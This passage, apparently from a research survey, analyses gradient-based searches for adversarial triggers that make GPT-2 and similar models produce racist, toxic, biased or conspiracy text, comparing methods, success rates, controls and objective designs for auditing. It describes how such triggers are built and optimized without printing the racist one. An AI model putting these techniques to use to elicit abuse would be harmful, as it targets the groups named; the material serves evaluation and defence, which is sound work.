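Jones and colleagues compared ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA on that task. They took their targets from CivilComments, a collection of comments on online news articles with human ratings of toxicity. From 1.8 million comments, they kept those that at least half of the raters considered toxic, then used only those of one to three tokens: 68 with one token, 332 with two and 592 with three.

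For each comment, each method searched for a prompt of two to eight tokens, with five runs from different random starting points. The models were GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. A run succeeded only if the model produced the comment word for word under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues also barred any prompt that shared a token with the target or contained a close variant of one, because including a phrase in the prompt can often make a model repeat it.

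ARCA did best in nearly every comparison, but on three-token comments all three methods failed more often than they succeeded. Some comments may be impossible to elicit with any prompt under greedy decoding, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates for only those comments that at least one run of any method had elicited. The table gives these adjusted rates for GPT-2 large, and the unadjusted rates from a second test whose targets were the names of the 100 US senators.

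| Targets for GPT-2 large | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic comments that some run reached | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators' names, any prompt | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Senators' names, lowercase prompts only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |

ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt on the toxic comments comes from averaging gradients, since the targets were fixed and the two methods otherwise worked alike. GBDA did badly despite having more time, about 20 seconds per search. When ARCA found a prompt for a three-token comment, it took 11.5 seconds on average.

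The adjusted rates are probably too high, because they exclude any comment for which a working prompt exists but all three methods missed it every time. ARCA's success rate on all the comments that GPT-2 could be made to write is therefore at most 58%, and may be much lower.

This task also differs from the 2019 attack by Wallace and colleagues, who searched for one trigger for thirty longer sentences and accepted text of a similar kind. Jones and colleagues searched for a separate prompt for each comment and required an exact match. Their test compares search methods well, but its percentages don't measure how often a search for a racist trigger would succeed.

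### What a failed search proves

A search may fail even though a trigger exists. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that ARCA and GBDA mostly failed against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. To find out whether the model was robust or the methods were weak, they tested both methods on problems that they knew had a solution, as He and Glass had done with theirs.

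Carlini and colleagues built the test problems by brute force. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. The model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", for example, but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket. They chose rare continuations like this one, with a probability of about one in a million, as targets and tested whether each method could find any sequence that produced them.

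ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues left out the 2019 search because they considered ARCA a stronger version of it.

These problems are harder than the ones ARCA was designed for, because fixed text separates the attacker's tokens from the model's output. A universal trigger is also separated from the output when a user's text comes after it. The low scores are therefore most relevant to that use, and they probably understate how well ARCA does when the target follows the trigger directly.

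A competition held in 2023 did include the 2019 search. The organizers had trained a language model to write each of 100 target strings after any of ten secret triggers. Contestants received the target strings and had to find triggers for them. According to Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the methods scored as follows, where 1 means that the model's greedy output matched the targets perfectly:

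| Method | Match with the targets |
|---|---|
| 2019 trigger search | 0.03 |
| GBDA | 0.056 |
| GCG, as publicly released | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.358 |
| GCG, as adapted by the winning team | 0.987 |

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of AutoPrompt, considers replacements at every position before making each change. Its two scores in the table are 0.068 and 0.987, so how people set up and run a search can evidently matter as much as which method they choose. The 0.03 may therefore partly reflect how the 2019 search was run. But anyone who relied on that search alone would have wrongly concluded that the targets were almost impossible to produce.

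The winning team's triggers worked, but most were not the secret ones. They scored 0.167 for similarity to the secret triggers, about what a contestant could get by submitting random sentences of a similar style. Like the 2019 restarts, this suggests that a target can have many working triggers, and that finding one reveals little about the others.

Recovering one particular input is harder, and the difficulty grows quickly with length. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, fed random tokens to several models and tried to recover the exact input from the models' output probabilities. For the smallest GPT-2, they recovered 99.9% of one-token inputs, 76.2% of six-token inputs and 0.2% of ten-token inputs. Their method found about four times as many exact inputs as the best earlier method in a comparison that included ARCA and GCG. Like GBDA, it works with mixtures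 of tokens, so GBDA's poor results don't rule out that whole approach.

Newer comparisons also suggest that the 2019 search was weak. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four recent models, using the same amount of computation for each, and basic HotFlip came last. A method that used random numbers in place of the gradient did about as well as standard GCG. This suggests that much of these searches' effectiveness comes from computing the true loss of many candidates, and less from using the gradient to select them.

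How much an auditor learns from a failed search depends on how often the search finds triggers that exist. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a working trigger exists, and the search then fails. If the search finds 11% of existing triggers, the chance falls only to 47%. If it finds 58%, the chance falls to 30%, and if it finds 90%, to 9%. Running the same search again adds less than these numbers suggest, because a trigger that the search missed once is probably one it tends to miss.

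It is hard to tell when the 2019 search has failed, because it always returns the lowest-loss trigger it found, and that loss does not show whether a much better one exists. Failing to find a given failure in a model does not certify that the model lacks it, and Jones and colleagues listed such certification as an unsolved problem. For one-token triggers and a fixed target set, an auditor can check whether a better trigger exists by scoring all 50,257 tokens, but there are too many six-token triggers to score them all.

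## What the 2019 triggers made GPT-2 write

The trigger that Wallace and colleagues found using the 117M model has six tokens, which spell three nonsense words followed by one that names a racial group. They gave GPT-2 the trigger with no user input after it, drew 100 texts by top-k sampling with k = 10, read them all, and judged 63 explicitly racist. They then gave the same trigger to the 345M model, which the search had never used, and judged 58 of its 100 texts explicitly racist.

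### Labelling the texts

Each text was supposed to get one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | 117M model | 345M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | About race and offensive | 63% | 58% |
| Racial | About race but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive | Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| Other | Neither | 2% | 3% |
| Total | | 110% | 100% |

The figures for the 117M model add up to 110%, although the labels are mutually exclusive. Wallace and colleagues report that 98% of the texts were racial or offensive, which fits the 2% labelled "other", so the ten extra points must be in the first three rows. The mistake is probably in the 20% or the 25%, because each appears only once, while the 63% appears in both the main text and the appendix. If the 63% is wrong instead, the true figure would be 53%, which is still more than half.

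The 98% overstates how many texts were offensive because it includes some that the researchers considered inoffensive, such as one whose speaker denies hating certain groups. Between 78% and 88% of the texts were offensive, depending on which figure is wrong. For the 345M model, 79% were offensive.

The 95% confidence interval for 63 out of 100 texts runs from about 53% to 72%. It accounts for chance in sampling texts from this one trigger, but not for differences between triggers or between readers labeling the same texts.

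Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were judgement calls. One of the texts they labelled racist is a first-person rant that threatens to kill every member of a group. Another reads like a news report about a politician's remarks on black voters and a protest slogan, and a different reader might have judged it to be about race but not racist. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many people labelled each text or how often the labellers agreed.

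Sheng and colleagues later labelled their texts more carefully, with three annotators for each of 2,400 texts. The annotators judged how each text would affect the way most people see the person it describes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.53 when the researchers dropped labels such as "mixed" and kept only "negative", "no impact" and "positive". Explicit racism may be easier to recognize than these effects, but different readers could plausibly have changed the 63% by several points.

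### What the controls rule out

The name of a racial group, without the trigger's nonsense words, does not explain GPT-2's racist output. When Wallace and colleagues gave the model only the name, 2% of 100 texts contained explicit racism. The 95% interval for that figure is roughly 1% to 7%, far below the interval for the full trigger.

They also replaced the name with the names of other groups, and GPT-2 still produced what they call "egregious outputs". So the trigger doesn't work only with the name the search chose. They give no count for these versions, however, so the effect may have been weaker.

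Neither control shows what the nonsense words do without a group's name. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tested this by putting 100 random English words, one at a time, in the place of the name. Only 5 of the words led to problematic text. They also tried the trigger's four words in all 24 possible orders, and 6 orders produced coherent racist text. In 5 of those 6 the name came last. Since only 6 of the 24 orders put the name last, the results split sharply:

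| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Full trigger, 117M model | 63 of 100 texts explicitly racist |
| Group's name alone, 117M model | 2 of 100 texts explicitly racist |
| Another group's name in place of the original | Still egregious, no count given |
| A random English word in place of the name | 5 of 100 words led to problematic text |
| The four words reordered, name last | 5 of 6 orders produced coherent racist text |
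| The four words reordered, name elsewhere | 1 of 18 orders produced coherent racist text |

The last three rows count versions of the trigger instead of texts, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those in the first two. These rows suggest that the nonsense words prepare GPT-2 to write something hostile about whichever group is named next. If the name comes last, the model's text completes a sentence about that group. The order of the nonsense words seems to matter much less than the position of the name.

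Subhash and colleagues also deleted the nonsense words from left to right and generated 10 texts at each stage. Racist texts became less common with each deletion, and the racial group's name alone did not produce them, which agrees with the 2019 control. Nationalities also worked in place of the group's name, even though the target sentences did not mention them. All of these tests used one trigger, and the researchers judged the output themselves. The tests probably ran on OPT-350M, an open model from Meta, rather than GPT-2, though the paper is not explicit.

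Neither paper includes the useful control of putting random nonsense before the group's name and counting the racist texts GPT-2 writes. If such nonsense often had the same effect as the triggers, less of the 63% would be due to the search.

### Why the output is racist in general

GPT-2 did more than rephrase the target sentences. One published text from the 345M model starts with two groups, then condemns several others for their supposedly evil genes. Another opens by calling a group animals, and then the speaker complains of being tired of racist comments. The trigger seems to have led the model to produce angry writing about race, some of which comes from people who object to racism.

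Subhash and colleagues think the trigger works because GPT-2 represents it internally much as it represents racist text, so the model continues as if it had read something meaningful. To test this, they took the 768 numbers that the 117M model's last layer produces for each token and averaged them across the tokens in each text. The texts were the trigger, three versions of it with other groups' names, the target sentences, racist sentences the search had not used, and several kinds of harmless text. They then used UMAP to compress each text's 768 averages to between 3 and 250 numbers.

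On average, the triggers were closest to the target sentences and the other racist sentences. They were further from positive sentences about racial and religious groups, so the resemblance probably doesn't come only from mentioning such groups. The evidence is still indirect. Subhash and colleagues warn that compression can distort distances, and the similarity in internal numbers may not be what causes the racist output.

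### Transfer to the 345M model

The 2019 trigger probably does not depend on an accident in the weights of the model it was optimized on, because it also worked on the larger 345M model, which has different weights. There, 58% of the texts were explicitly racist (95% interval about 48% to 67%), and chance could easily explain the difference from the smaller model's 63%. Wallace and colleagues also found the larger model's texts more fluent, which arguably makes them more useful to someone who wants to spread them.

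However, OpenAI trained both models on the same web pages, and both split text into the same tokens, so the trigger could still depend on something peculiar to that training text or vocabulary. OPT-350M is a better test because it comes from a different developer. Subhash and colleagues found that the trigger produced racist and offensive text there too, but they did not report how often. They also observed that triggers tend to transfer between models that use the same method to split text into tokens, so even this test may not have been very demanding.

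### Does it work before a user's text?

The 63% and 58% figures were both measured with the trigger alone, with no user text after it. Wallace and colleagues claim that the trigger also produces racist output when it precedes user text unrelated to race. Their evidence is two examples and an invitation to try the online demo.

In one example the user's text is "my mother", and GPT-2 continues with the mother calling the speaker a racist and being right about it. In the other the user's text is "yesterday", and the model writes a confused, profane line that mentions race. Both continuations bring up race though the user's text doesn't. Neither is as extreme as the rants that followed the trigger alone, and two examples are too few to show how often this happens. Measuring that would require running many ordinary inputs with and without the trigger and counting the racist continuations.

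Related experiments make the claim plausible. Sheng and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make the chatbot DialoGPT speak better of people, and placed it before questions such as "What was Molly known for?" They scored the replies with a classifier that gave higher scores to more favorable descriptions of the person. The trigger raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.53 for typically Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for typically White names. It worked about as well for names not used in the search. A trigger can therefore change the output even when a user's question comes between them, at least if the search included such questions, as this one did.

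Mehrabi and colleagues used the 2019 objective to find toxic triggers and tested them in conversations between two copies of DialoGPT. They inserted the trigger at the third turn of 100 conversations, half on neutral topics and half on more sensitive ones. Three people rated each reply, and around 20% of the ratings were "toxic". That is far below 63%, but the model, triggers and labels differed. The other text came before the trigger, so the experiment does not test the effect of user text between the trigger and the reply.

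### How often GPT-2 is toxic without a trigger

Wallace and colleagues did not label any texts that GPT-2 wrote with no trigger at all. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Gehman and colleagues. Besides generating text with no prompt, they gave GPT-2 about 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from the web, and drew 25 texts after each one. "Toxic" again means a detector score of 0.5 or more. The smallest GPT-2 did as follows:

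| What GPT-2 continued | Average worst score in 25 texts | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 | Implied share of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker only | 0.44 | 33% | About 1.6% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.51 | 48% | At least 2.6% |
| Toxic prompts | 0.75 | 88% | At least 8% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If each text is toxic with probability r, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is 1 − (1 − r)²⁵, and solving for r gives the share. For the prompts this share is only a minimum, because some prompts lead to toxic text much more often than others, and the average r must then be higher to reach the same 48% or 88%.

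Without a prompt, the 345M model was somewhat more toxic than the smallest one. It had a 45% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25, which works out to about 2.4% of texts. With prompts, the two models were about equally toxic.

Measuring the worst of 25 texts is a poor way to compare triggers, though it makes sense for a rare problem. Triggers with rates of 30% and 63% would both almost certainly produce at least one racist text in every batch. Even the group's name alone, at 2%, would do so in about 40% of batches.

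It is tempting to set the 1.6% against the 63% and say that the trigger made GPT-2 forty times as toxic, but the two numbers measure different things:

- Gehman and colleagues counted toxicity of any kind, which their detector defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments. The 63% counts only explicit racism.
- Their texts had at most 20 tokens, while many of the published 2019 texts run to a paragraph and so have more room for something offensive. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 1.6% chance of being toxic, about 8% of 100-token texts would contain a toxic stretch.
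- They used nucleus sampling, which can pick less likely tokens than top-k sampling with k = 10 allows.
- The 2019 trigger steers GPT-2 towards text that mentions minority groups, which the detector tends to overrate. On the other hand, a detector that scores only the model's continuation would miss the group's name at the end of the trigger, and might not recognize "are all evil" as racist.

The detector has also changed since 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the same prompts again in February 2023, and the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The same GPT-2 continuations also received lower toxicity scores. Anyone who ran the 2019 trigger today and scored the output automatically would need to score, on the same day, texts written without the trigger for comparison.

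The 2% for the group's name alone is a better baseline for the 63%, because both figures measure explicit racism and come from the same researchers. The automatic scores are mainly useful as strong evidence that GPT-2 does not write this way most of the time.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Subhash and colleagues came closest to repeating the GPT-2 experiment, but they reused the published trigger instead of searching for a new racist one, and they did not report a rate for the full trigger. Sheng and colleagues ran new searches on the smallest GPT-2 and compared the results with text generated without a trigger. They labelled 1,000 texts per condition automatically, and people checked a sample. Their triggers shifted how favourably GPT-2 described different groups in the intended directions, which supports the general method. But they were looking for something milder than racist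 rants, so their results cannot confirm the 63% figure.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a project by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, builds on the code of the 2019 paper and has nearly the same title. It reports results only for the 2019 attacks on classifiers, which judge film reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. It uses GPT-2 only to measure how natural a trigger sounds, so it has no results on what GPT-2 writes after one.

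### No figures for the targets

The search optimized the likelihood of the target sentences, but Wallace and colleagues report a different measure. They do not report how likely those sentences were after the final trigger, or how much the search had raised that likelihood. They also do not say whether any of the 200 texts reproduced a target sentence exactly.

Publishing the final loss would have helped others check the search, but a single trigger could not show how target likelihood and racist output are related. To show that, the researchers would have needed to count the racist texts generated after each of several triggers with different losses, including some from early in the search. They already had some of these triggers, because each search passes through many intermediate ones.

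## How the target set limits what is found

The thirty target sentences that Wallace and colleagues used for GPT-2 shared features besides racism, and a search can lower its loss by making any shared feature more likely.

### What a list fixes besides toxicity

Opening words are the simplest case. If 20 of 30 targets begin with "the", a trigger that makes "the" ten times as likely at the start of a text lowers the average loss by 1.5, whatever GPT-2 writes next. Similarly, targets in lower case without full stops favour triggers that lead to text in that style. Length affects a target's weight because the loss is a sum over tokens, so a 20-token target contributes twice as many terms as a 10-token one. But the later words in a long sentence depend mostly on the earlier ones, so the trigger probably has most of its effect on the first few.

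The target list also limits the search to certain kinds of harm against certain people. Suppose some trigger makes GPT-2 threaten the reader. If the list contains only racist statements, the threats won't raise the trigger's score unless they happen to share words with those statements. The search could try the trigger and discard it without the auditor knowing.

Topic is harder to separate from meaning, because most of the words in a statement usually indicate its topic. "The earth is flat" and "the earth is round" differ in only one of their four words. The table below extends the four-token example used earlier for the loss with a probability for "round", and compares two possible new triggers. The topic trigger makes GPT-2 more likely to write about the earth, and the stance trigger makes it more likely to call the earth flat once it is writing about the earth.

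| | Original trigger | Topic trigger | Stance trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "earth" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "flat" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| "round" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "the earth is flat" | 0.00005 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |
| Probability of "the earth is round" | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.00002 |
| Usual loss for "the earth is flat" | 9.90 | 6.32 | 7.42 |

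A search that maximizes the likelihood of "the earth is flat" would select the topic trigger, which makes the sentence 36 times as likely, over the stance trigger, which makes it 12 times as likely. But after the topic trigger, GPT-2 writes "the earth is round" twice as often as "the earth is flat", and a search for "the earth is round" would select the same trigger.

### Four topics and twelve lists

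Heidenreich and Williams showed how far this happens in practice by keeping the 2019 search settings and the smallest GPT-2 and changing only the targets. The new targets covered vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the shape of the earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory that some people see as a forerunner of QAnon. They included the shape of the earth because they could publish triggers for it without much risk of harm.

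For each topic, they wrote one list of sentences supporting a statement, such as "Vaccines are safe", one opposing it, and one mixing the two. They condensed documents that argued or described each position, including the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, into ten short sentences per stance. One sentence supporting the flat earth was "your senses are proof the world is flat".

They then searched for 50 different triggers per list and drew 20 texts from GPT-2 after each trigger, for a total of 600 triggers and 12,000 texts. They labelled the texts by hand, counting a text as on topic if it discussed the particular issue. They also labelled the stance of each on-topic text by whether it looked more like the supporting or the opposing targets, with a third label for neutral, ambiguous and contradictory texts.

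The table gives the average share of on-topic texts over the 50 triggers, with the best single trigger in brackets.

| Topic | Supporting targets | Mixed targets | Opposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is flat | 17% (75%) | 19% (70%) | 6% (55%) |
| Vaccines are safe | 88% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| PizzaGate is real | 17% (50%) | 50% (95%) | 39% (90%) |
| Human-caused climate change is real | 85% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 73% (100%) |

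For vaccines and climate change, almost every trigger the search returned made GPT-2 write about the subject. The averages for the other two topics are much lower, though every list produced at least one trigger that worked half the time.

The bracketed figures are inflated because Heidenreich and Williams picked the best of 50 triggers using the same 20 texts that they report results on. If every trigger from the supporting vaccine list had a true rate of 88%, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one scored 20 out of 20. But luck cannot explain the best flat-earth trigger's score of 15 out of 20, since its list averaged 17% and a trigger with that true rate would almost never score so high. The triggers from that list must differ in their true rates, even though they all came from the same ten sentences and the same loss.

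The choice of sentences also affected the results. The average differed between the supporting and opposing lists by 11 points for the flat earth, 12 for climate change and 22 for PizzaGate, and each gap is at least four times its standard error. Only the vaccine gap was small enough to be chance. An auditor who had written only the supporting PizzaGate list would have concluded that GPT-2 rarely takes up the subject, but with the mixed list it did so three times as often.

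Some of these gaps may come from incidental wording in the target sentences. One of the published sentences opposing the flat earth is "we live in a heliocentric solar system", which doesn't mention the earth's shape. A trigger that made this sentence likely might well lead to general astronomy, which would be labeled off topic. Something similar happened with the one failed trigger that Heidenreich and Williams published, which contained the words "Earth" and "relativity". GPT-2 followed it with passages on gravity and Einstein.

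In a poster on the same experiments, Heidenreich and Williams call the target sentences "critical" to finding a trigger and recommend using sentence fragments as targets. The differences between their lists support the claim that the targets are critical. Heidenreich and Williams don't compare fragments with full sentences, so their recommendation is only practical advice.

They also don't report what GPT-2 writes after a plain topic word. The published flat-earth triggers contain pieces such as "earth", "Flat" and "spherical", and the word "vaccines" alone as a prompt would presumably produce a lot of text about vaccines. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 88% required a search. Wallace and colleagues ran such a control in 2019 by testing the group's name alone.

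### Topic came through and stance often did not

For climate change, the triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused warming, whichever list of target sentences the search used. For vaccines, they tended to produce anti-vaccine text. Target sentences that took the opposite position weakened these tendencies but on average did not reverse them. Even the best trigger for producing text that accepted human-caused warming came from a search that used the sentences opposing that view.

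We would expect this result from the toy example. The search found prefixes that made GPT-2 write about the climate, and the output then took whichever side GPT-2's training text made more likely. The opposing sentences still contained the vocabulary of the debate, which was apparently enough for the search to find prefixes that led to the topic.

For the flat earth and PizzaGate, by contrast, changing the stance of the targets did change the stance of the texts in the intended direction. Heidenreich and Williams speculate that GPT-2 may have absorbed separate filter bubbles around these topics and may reflect the disconnect between the opposing views. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited, since an average of only 6% of the texts from the opposing flat-earth list were on topic, or about 60 out of 1,000.

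Even a successful trigger did not always make GPT-2 consistently claim that the earth was flat. After one of the flat-earth triggers, GPT-2 wrote in one text that the earth was spherical. In another, it described a flat, rectangular sphere that did not rotate, then added that the earth was spherical.

The 2019 labels show the same gap, but smaller. With the larger model, 76% of the texts were about race and 58% were explicitly racist. GPT-2's training text evidently contained enough hostile writing about race that text the model generated on the topic was often hostile too. A harm that is rarer in writing about its topic would probably appear less often. The climate result also suggests that a search using sentences that condemn racism might find a trigger for racist text.

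### Raising some sentences and lowering others

Giving the search a second list of sentences to make less likely can stop it from finding triggers that only match the topic. Sheng and colleagues did this in the bias experiments already mentioned, sorting target sentences by regard, which they define as the general social perception of a group of people. Regard differs from sentiment. "[PERSON], known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad, but its regard is positive because it shows the person in a good light.

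Their targets were 117 sentences with negative regard, 93 neutral ones and 92 positive ones. They paired these with inputs that named a group, such as "The woman was described as". For a set of targets Y and a set of inputs X, the basic quantity is the familiar sum of log-probabilities after the trigger t:

F(Y, X) = Σ log P(y | t, x), summed over all pairs of an input x and a target y

To make GPT-2 write badly of group 1 and well of group 2, the search maximizes

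α × [F(negative, group 1) + F(positive, group 2)] − β × [F(positive, group 1) + F(negative, group 2)]

The weights α and β set the balance between raising the likelihood of the wanted sentences and lowering that of the unwanted ones. Sheng and colleagues tried values of 0, 1 and 2 and found that 1 for both worked best. Early tests also suggested that subtracting the terms for the unwanted sentences strengthened the intended associations.

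The subtraction also keeps a trigger from scoring well just because it makes all the sentences more likely. Suppose a trigger makes every sentence, positive or negative, more likely by the same factor after both groups' names, perhaps because all the sentences are short and in the past tense. With equal weights, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the trigger's score doesn't rise. In the toy example, a search that maximized log P("the earth is flat") − log P("the earth is round") would choose the stance trigger, which scores 3.40, over the original trigger and the topic trigger, which both score −0.69.

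The subtracted terms also have a drawback. Making an unwanted sentence ten times less likely raises the objective as much as making a wanted one ten times more likely, but if the unwanted sentence already had only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, the change makes almost no difference to what a reader sees.

Sheng and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 on three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. Without a trigger, the model wrote more negatively about one group in each pair. They searched for triggers that would widen each gap and triggers that would reverse it, then generated 1,000 texts for each group under each condition and labelled them with a classifier. Both kinds of trigger had the intended effect in all three pairs. A third kind, found by making neutral and positive sentences more likely and negative ones less likely for both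 groups, narrowed all three gaps.

The classifier was right on 80% of its test sentences. It also appears to have been trained on the collection that supplied the targets, so it might give higher scores to text that resembles the targets in ways readers would not care about. This is probably not a serious problem, because human labels for a sample of the texts followed similar trends, and average human and classifier scores had a rank correlation of 0.69.

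The triggers still influenced the topic of the generated text. One trigger that Sheng and colleagues found contained the words "Ministers" and "UNESCO", and GPT-2 followed it with text about international relations for both racial groups. Within that subject, GPT-2 often used words for criminals when writing about one group and words for diplomats when writing about the other. A second trigger contained the names of a video game and a games company, and led to text about games. The search apparently found subjects in which GPT-2 treats the two groups differently. This helps an auditor locate the bias, but each trigger reveals it in only one subject.

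Sheng and colleagues describe their triggers as giving a lower bound on how vulnerable GPT-2 is to this kind of bias, because a better method of control would presumably induce more of it. A trigger that works proves that the model can behave at least that badly. A different set of target sentences might also lead to something worse, even with the same search.

### Evidence that the exact sentences matter little

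Wallace and colleagues got similar results from racist tweets and from their own thirty statements, which is the best argument that the target sentences' style, length and opening words did not drive the search. Strangers wrote the tweets for their own purposes, so the two sets presumably differed in these features, and the results should have differed too if the features had mattered. The trigger also worked with other groups' names and with nationalities, which supports the same conclusion.

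The same paper has a cleaner example from question answering. The model there answers by copying a phrase from a paragraph, and the trigger is a string of words, added to the paragraph, that contains the attacker's chosen answer. After the search, Wallace and colleagues replaced that answer with one the search had never used and kept the rest of the trigger:

| Question type | Success with the original answer | Success with a new answer |
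|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Who | 48.3% | 40.8% |
| When | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Where | 46.7% | 49.2% |

The triggers were clearly not specific to one answer. But this model only has to copy a phrase from its input, so the surrounding words need only mark that phrase as the answer to a "who" or "where" question. GPT-2 has to generate the racist text itself, so its triggers could depend more on the targets.

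The comparison between tweets and statements also tests only a change in wording, because both sets were racist. It suggests that the wording of racist targets matters little, at least for getting racist text, but it can't show that racist targets would lead to other kinds of abuse. Heidenreich and Williams changed the stance within a topic and got large differences for PizzaGate and almost none for vaccines. I wouldn't treat it as a rule, but the two results together suggest that a target list matters most when its topic is narrow and GPT-2 seldom writes about it.

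### Leaving the output free

The alternative is to have no list at all. The attacker describes the output by a score, and the search chooses the output text along with the prompt. Jones and colleagues did this with ARCA, the method that did best at finding prompts for fixed toxic comments. For a prompt x and an output o, they maximized

Σ log(1 − toxicity of each token in x) + Σ log(toxicity of each token in o) + λ log P(o | x)

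The first sum favours harmless prompts and the second favours toxic outputs. The last term, weighted by λ, favours pairs where the model is likely to write the output after the prompt. Without this term, the search could pair a polite prompt with an insult that the model would never produce.

A run succeeded if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5, and the model produced the output under greedy decoding. ARCA reliably found prompt-output pairs that met these criteria for both GPT-2 large and GPT-J, at every combination of prompt and output lengths that Jones and colleagues tried, while AutoPrompt never found one with the same objective.

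The reason is that the two methods pick output tokens differently. AutoPrompt uses a gradient, which shows how an output token affects the tokens after it but not how likely the model is to write that token. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is exactly zero because nothing comes after it. If the output so far is "the earth is", this gradient doesn't show that "flat" is a more natural next word than "soup". ARCA reads the probability of each possible next token directly from the model and adds it to its estimate. With a fixed target the problem doesn't arise, because the search never changes the output.

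When Jones and colleagues made the prompts start with a celebrity's name and added a term for readability, ARCA found hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic statements about the person, from crude insults to accusations of serious crimes. The main advantage over a list of target sentences is that nobody had to think of those accusations in advance. A search without a fixed target can also switch to toxic text that the model can be made to produce, instead of being stuck with a sentence that may be impossible to elicit with any prompt.

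The score also misses abuse made of individually harmless words, because it rates each token separately. Jones and colleagues chose it because their searches kept fooling the neural classifiers they tried first.

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, added a neural safety classifier to the search. The model writes a short response made of weighted mixtures of tokens, the classifier evaluates it, and the gradient passes back through both to the prompt. The search doesn't need teacher forcing because the mixtures let the gradient pass through the model's own writing. They tested the method on LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 2 billion parameters.

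The classifier used in the search labeled the responses to 71% of the prompts as unsafe. A larger, independent classifier labeled 33% as unsafe, and only 12% when it was given the response without the prompt. The classifier was evidently reacting to many of the prompts themselves. Adding a term that favors readable prompts raised the three figures to 94%, 86% and 62%, so the basic approach can work well.

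Jones and colleagues pair each prompt with one short output, and Wichers and colleagues optimize each prompt for responses of four tokens. Neither method searches for a universal trigger. To find one prefix that makes GPT-2 abusive in many ways, an auditor would have to average a score like theirs over many sampled texts, which takes far more computation than scoring thirty fixed sentences.

### Testing on sentences the search has not used

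An auditor who keeps the list can at least measure how much depends on it. The method is the usual one in machine learning: search with one part of a varied target set, A, and then test the trigger on another part, B. The first measurement is the average gain in log-probability,

gain on B = average over y in B of [log P(y | trigger found with A) − log P(y | random trigger)]

A gain of 2.3 means that the sentences in B became about ten times as likely. This gain should be compared with the gain from random tokens of the same length, since any strange prefix may change GPT-2's style.

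What a gain means depends on how the auditor splits the set. A random split shows only whether the trigger exploits the wording of particular sentences. To learn more, the auditor has to hold out sentences that differ from A in a known way. After a search on flat-earth claims, for instance:

| Held-out sentences | What a large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Other flat-earth claims in different words | The trigger does not depend on the exact wording |
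| Statements that the earth is round | The trigger sets the topic and leaves the stance open |
| Harmless sentences with the same openings and length | The trigger works partly through style |
| Claims that the moon landing was faked | The trigger leads to conspiracy theories in general |

For toxic text, the auditor could leave out one targeted group or one kind of abuse at a time. These measurements take little compute because the program only scores sentences. The auditor should then sample text from the model after each trigger and have people label it by kind of harm, including kinds that were not in A.

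Several of the experiments above include part of this test. Heidenreich and Williams counted supporting texts after triggers from opposing targets and found that stance often failed to carry over. In their work on the chatbot DialoGPT, Sheng and colleagues held out people's names but not target sentences. Triggers they found using names from only one group could work for other groups, but triggers from a mixture of names worked better across groups, which is direct evidence that a more varied set helps. Mehrabi and colleagues held out toxicity detectors. They chose attacks using one detector, and two others also rated the replies as toxic. This rules out attacks that fool only the detector used to choose them, but doesn't address the choice of targets.

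*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the full test, though it does not concern toxicity. The researchers started from an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe how stars form, and had a model write 100 documents in response. They then searched for a different prompt that made those documents as likely as possible. This is the 2019 objective with a much better target set, because the targets are a random sample of what the model writes after the original prompt, rather than thirty hand-written sentences.

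It also gives them a way to measure success beyond the list. They compared the two prompts by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions, estimated from sampled documents. For the request about stars, the garbled prompt that the search found had a divergence of 4.4 from the original, while a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4 had 16.3. Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion ended closer to the original than the suggestion itself in 92% of cases. Such an estimate is a held-out test only if it uses different documents from the search.

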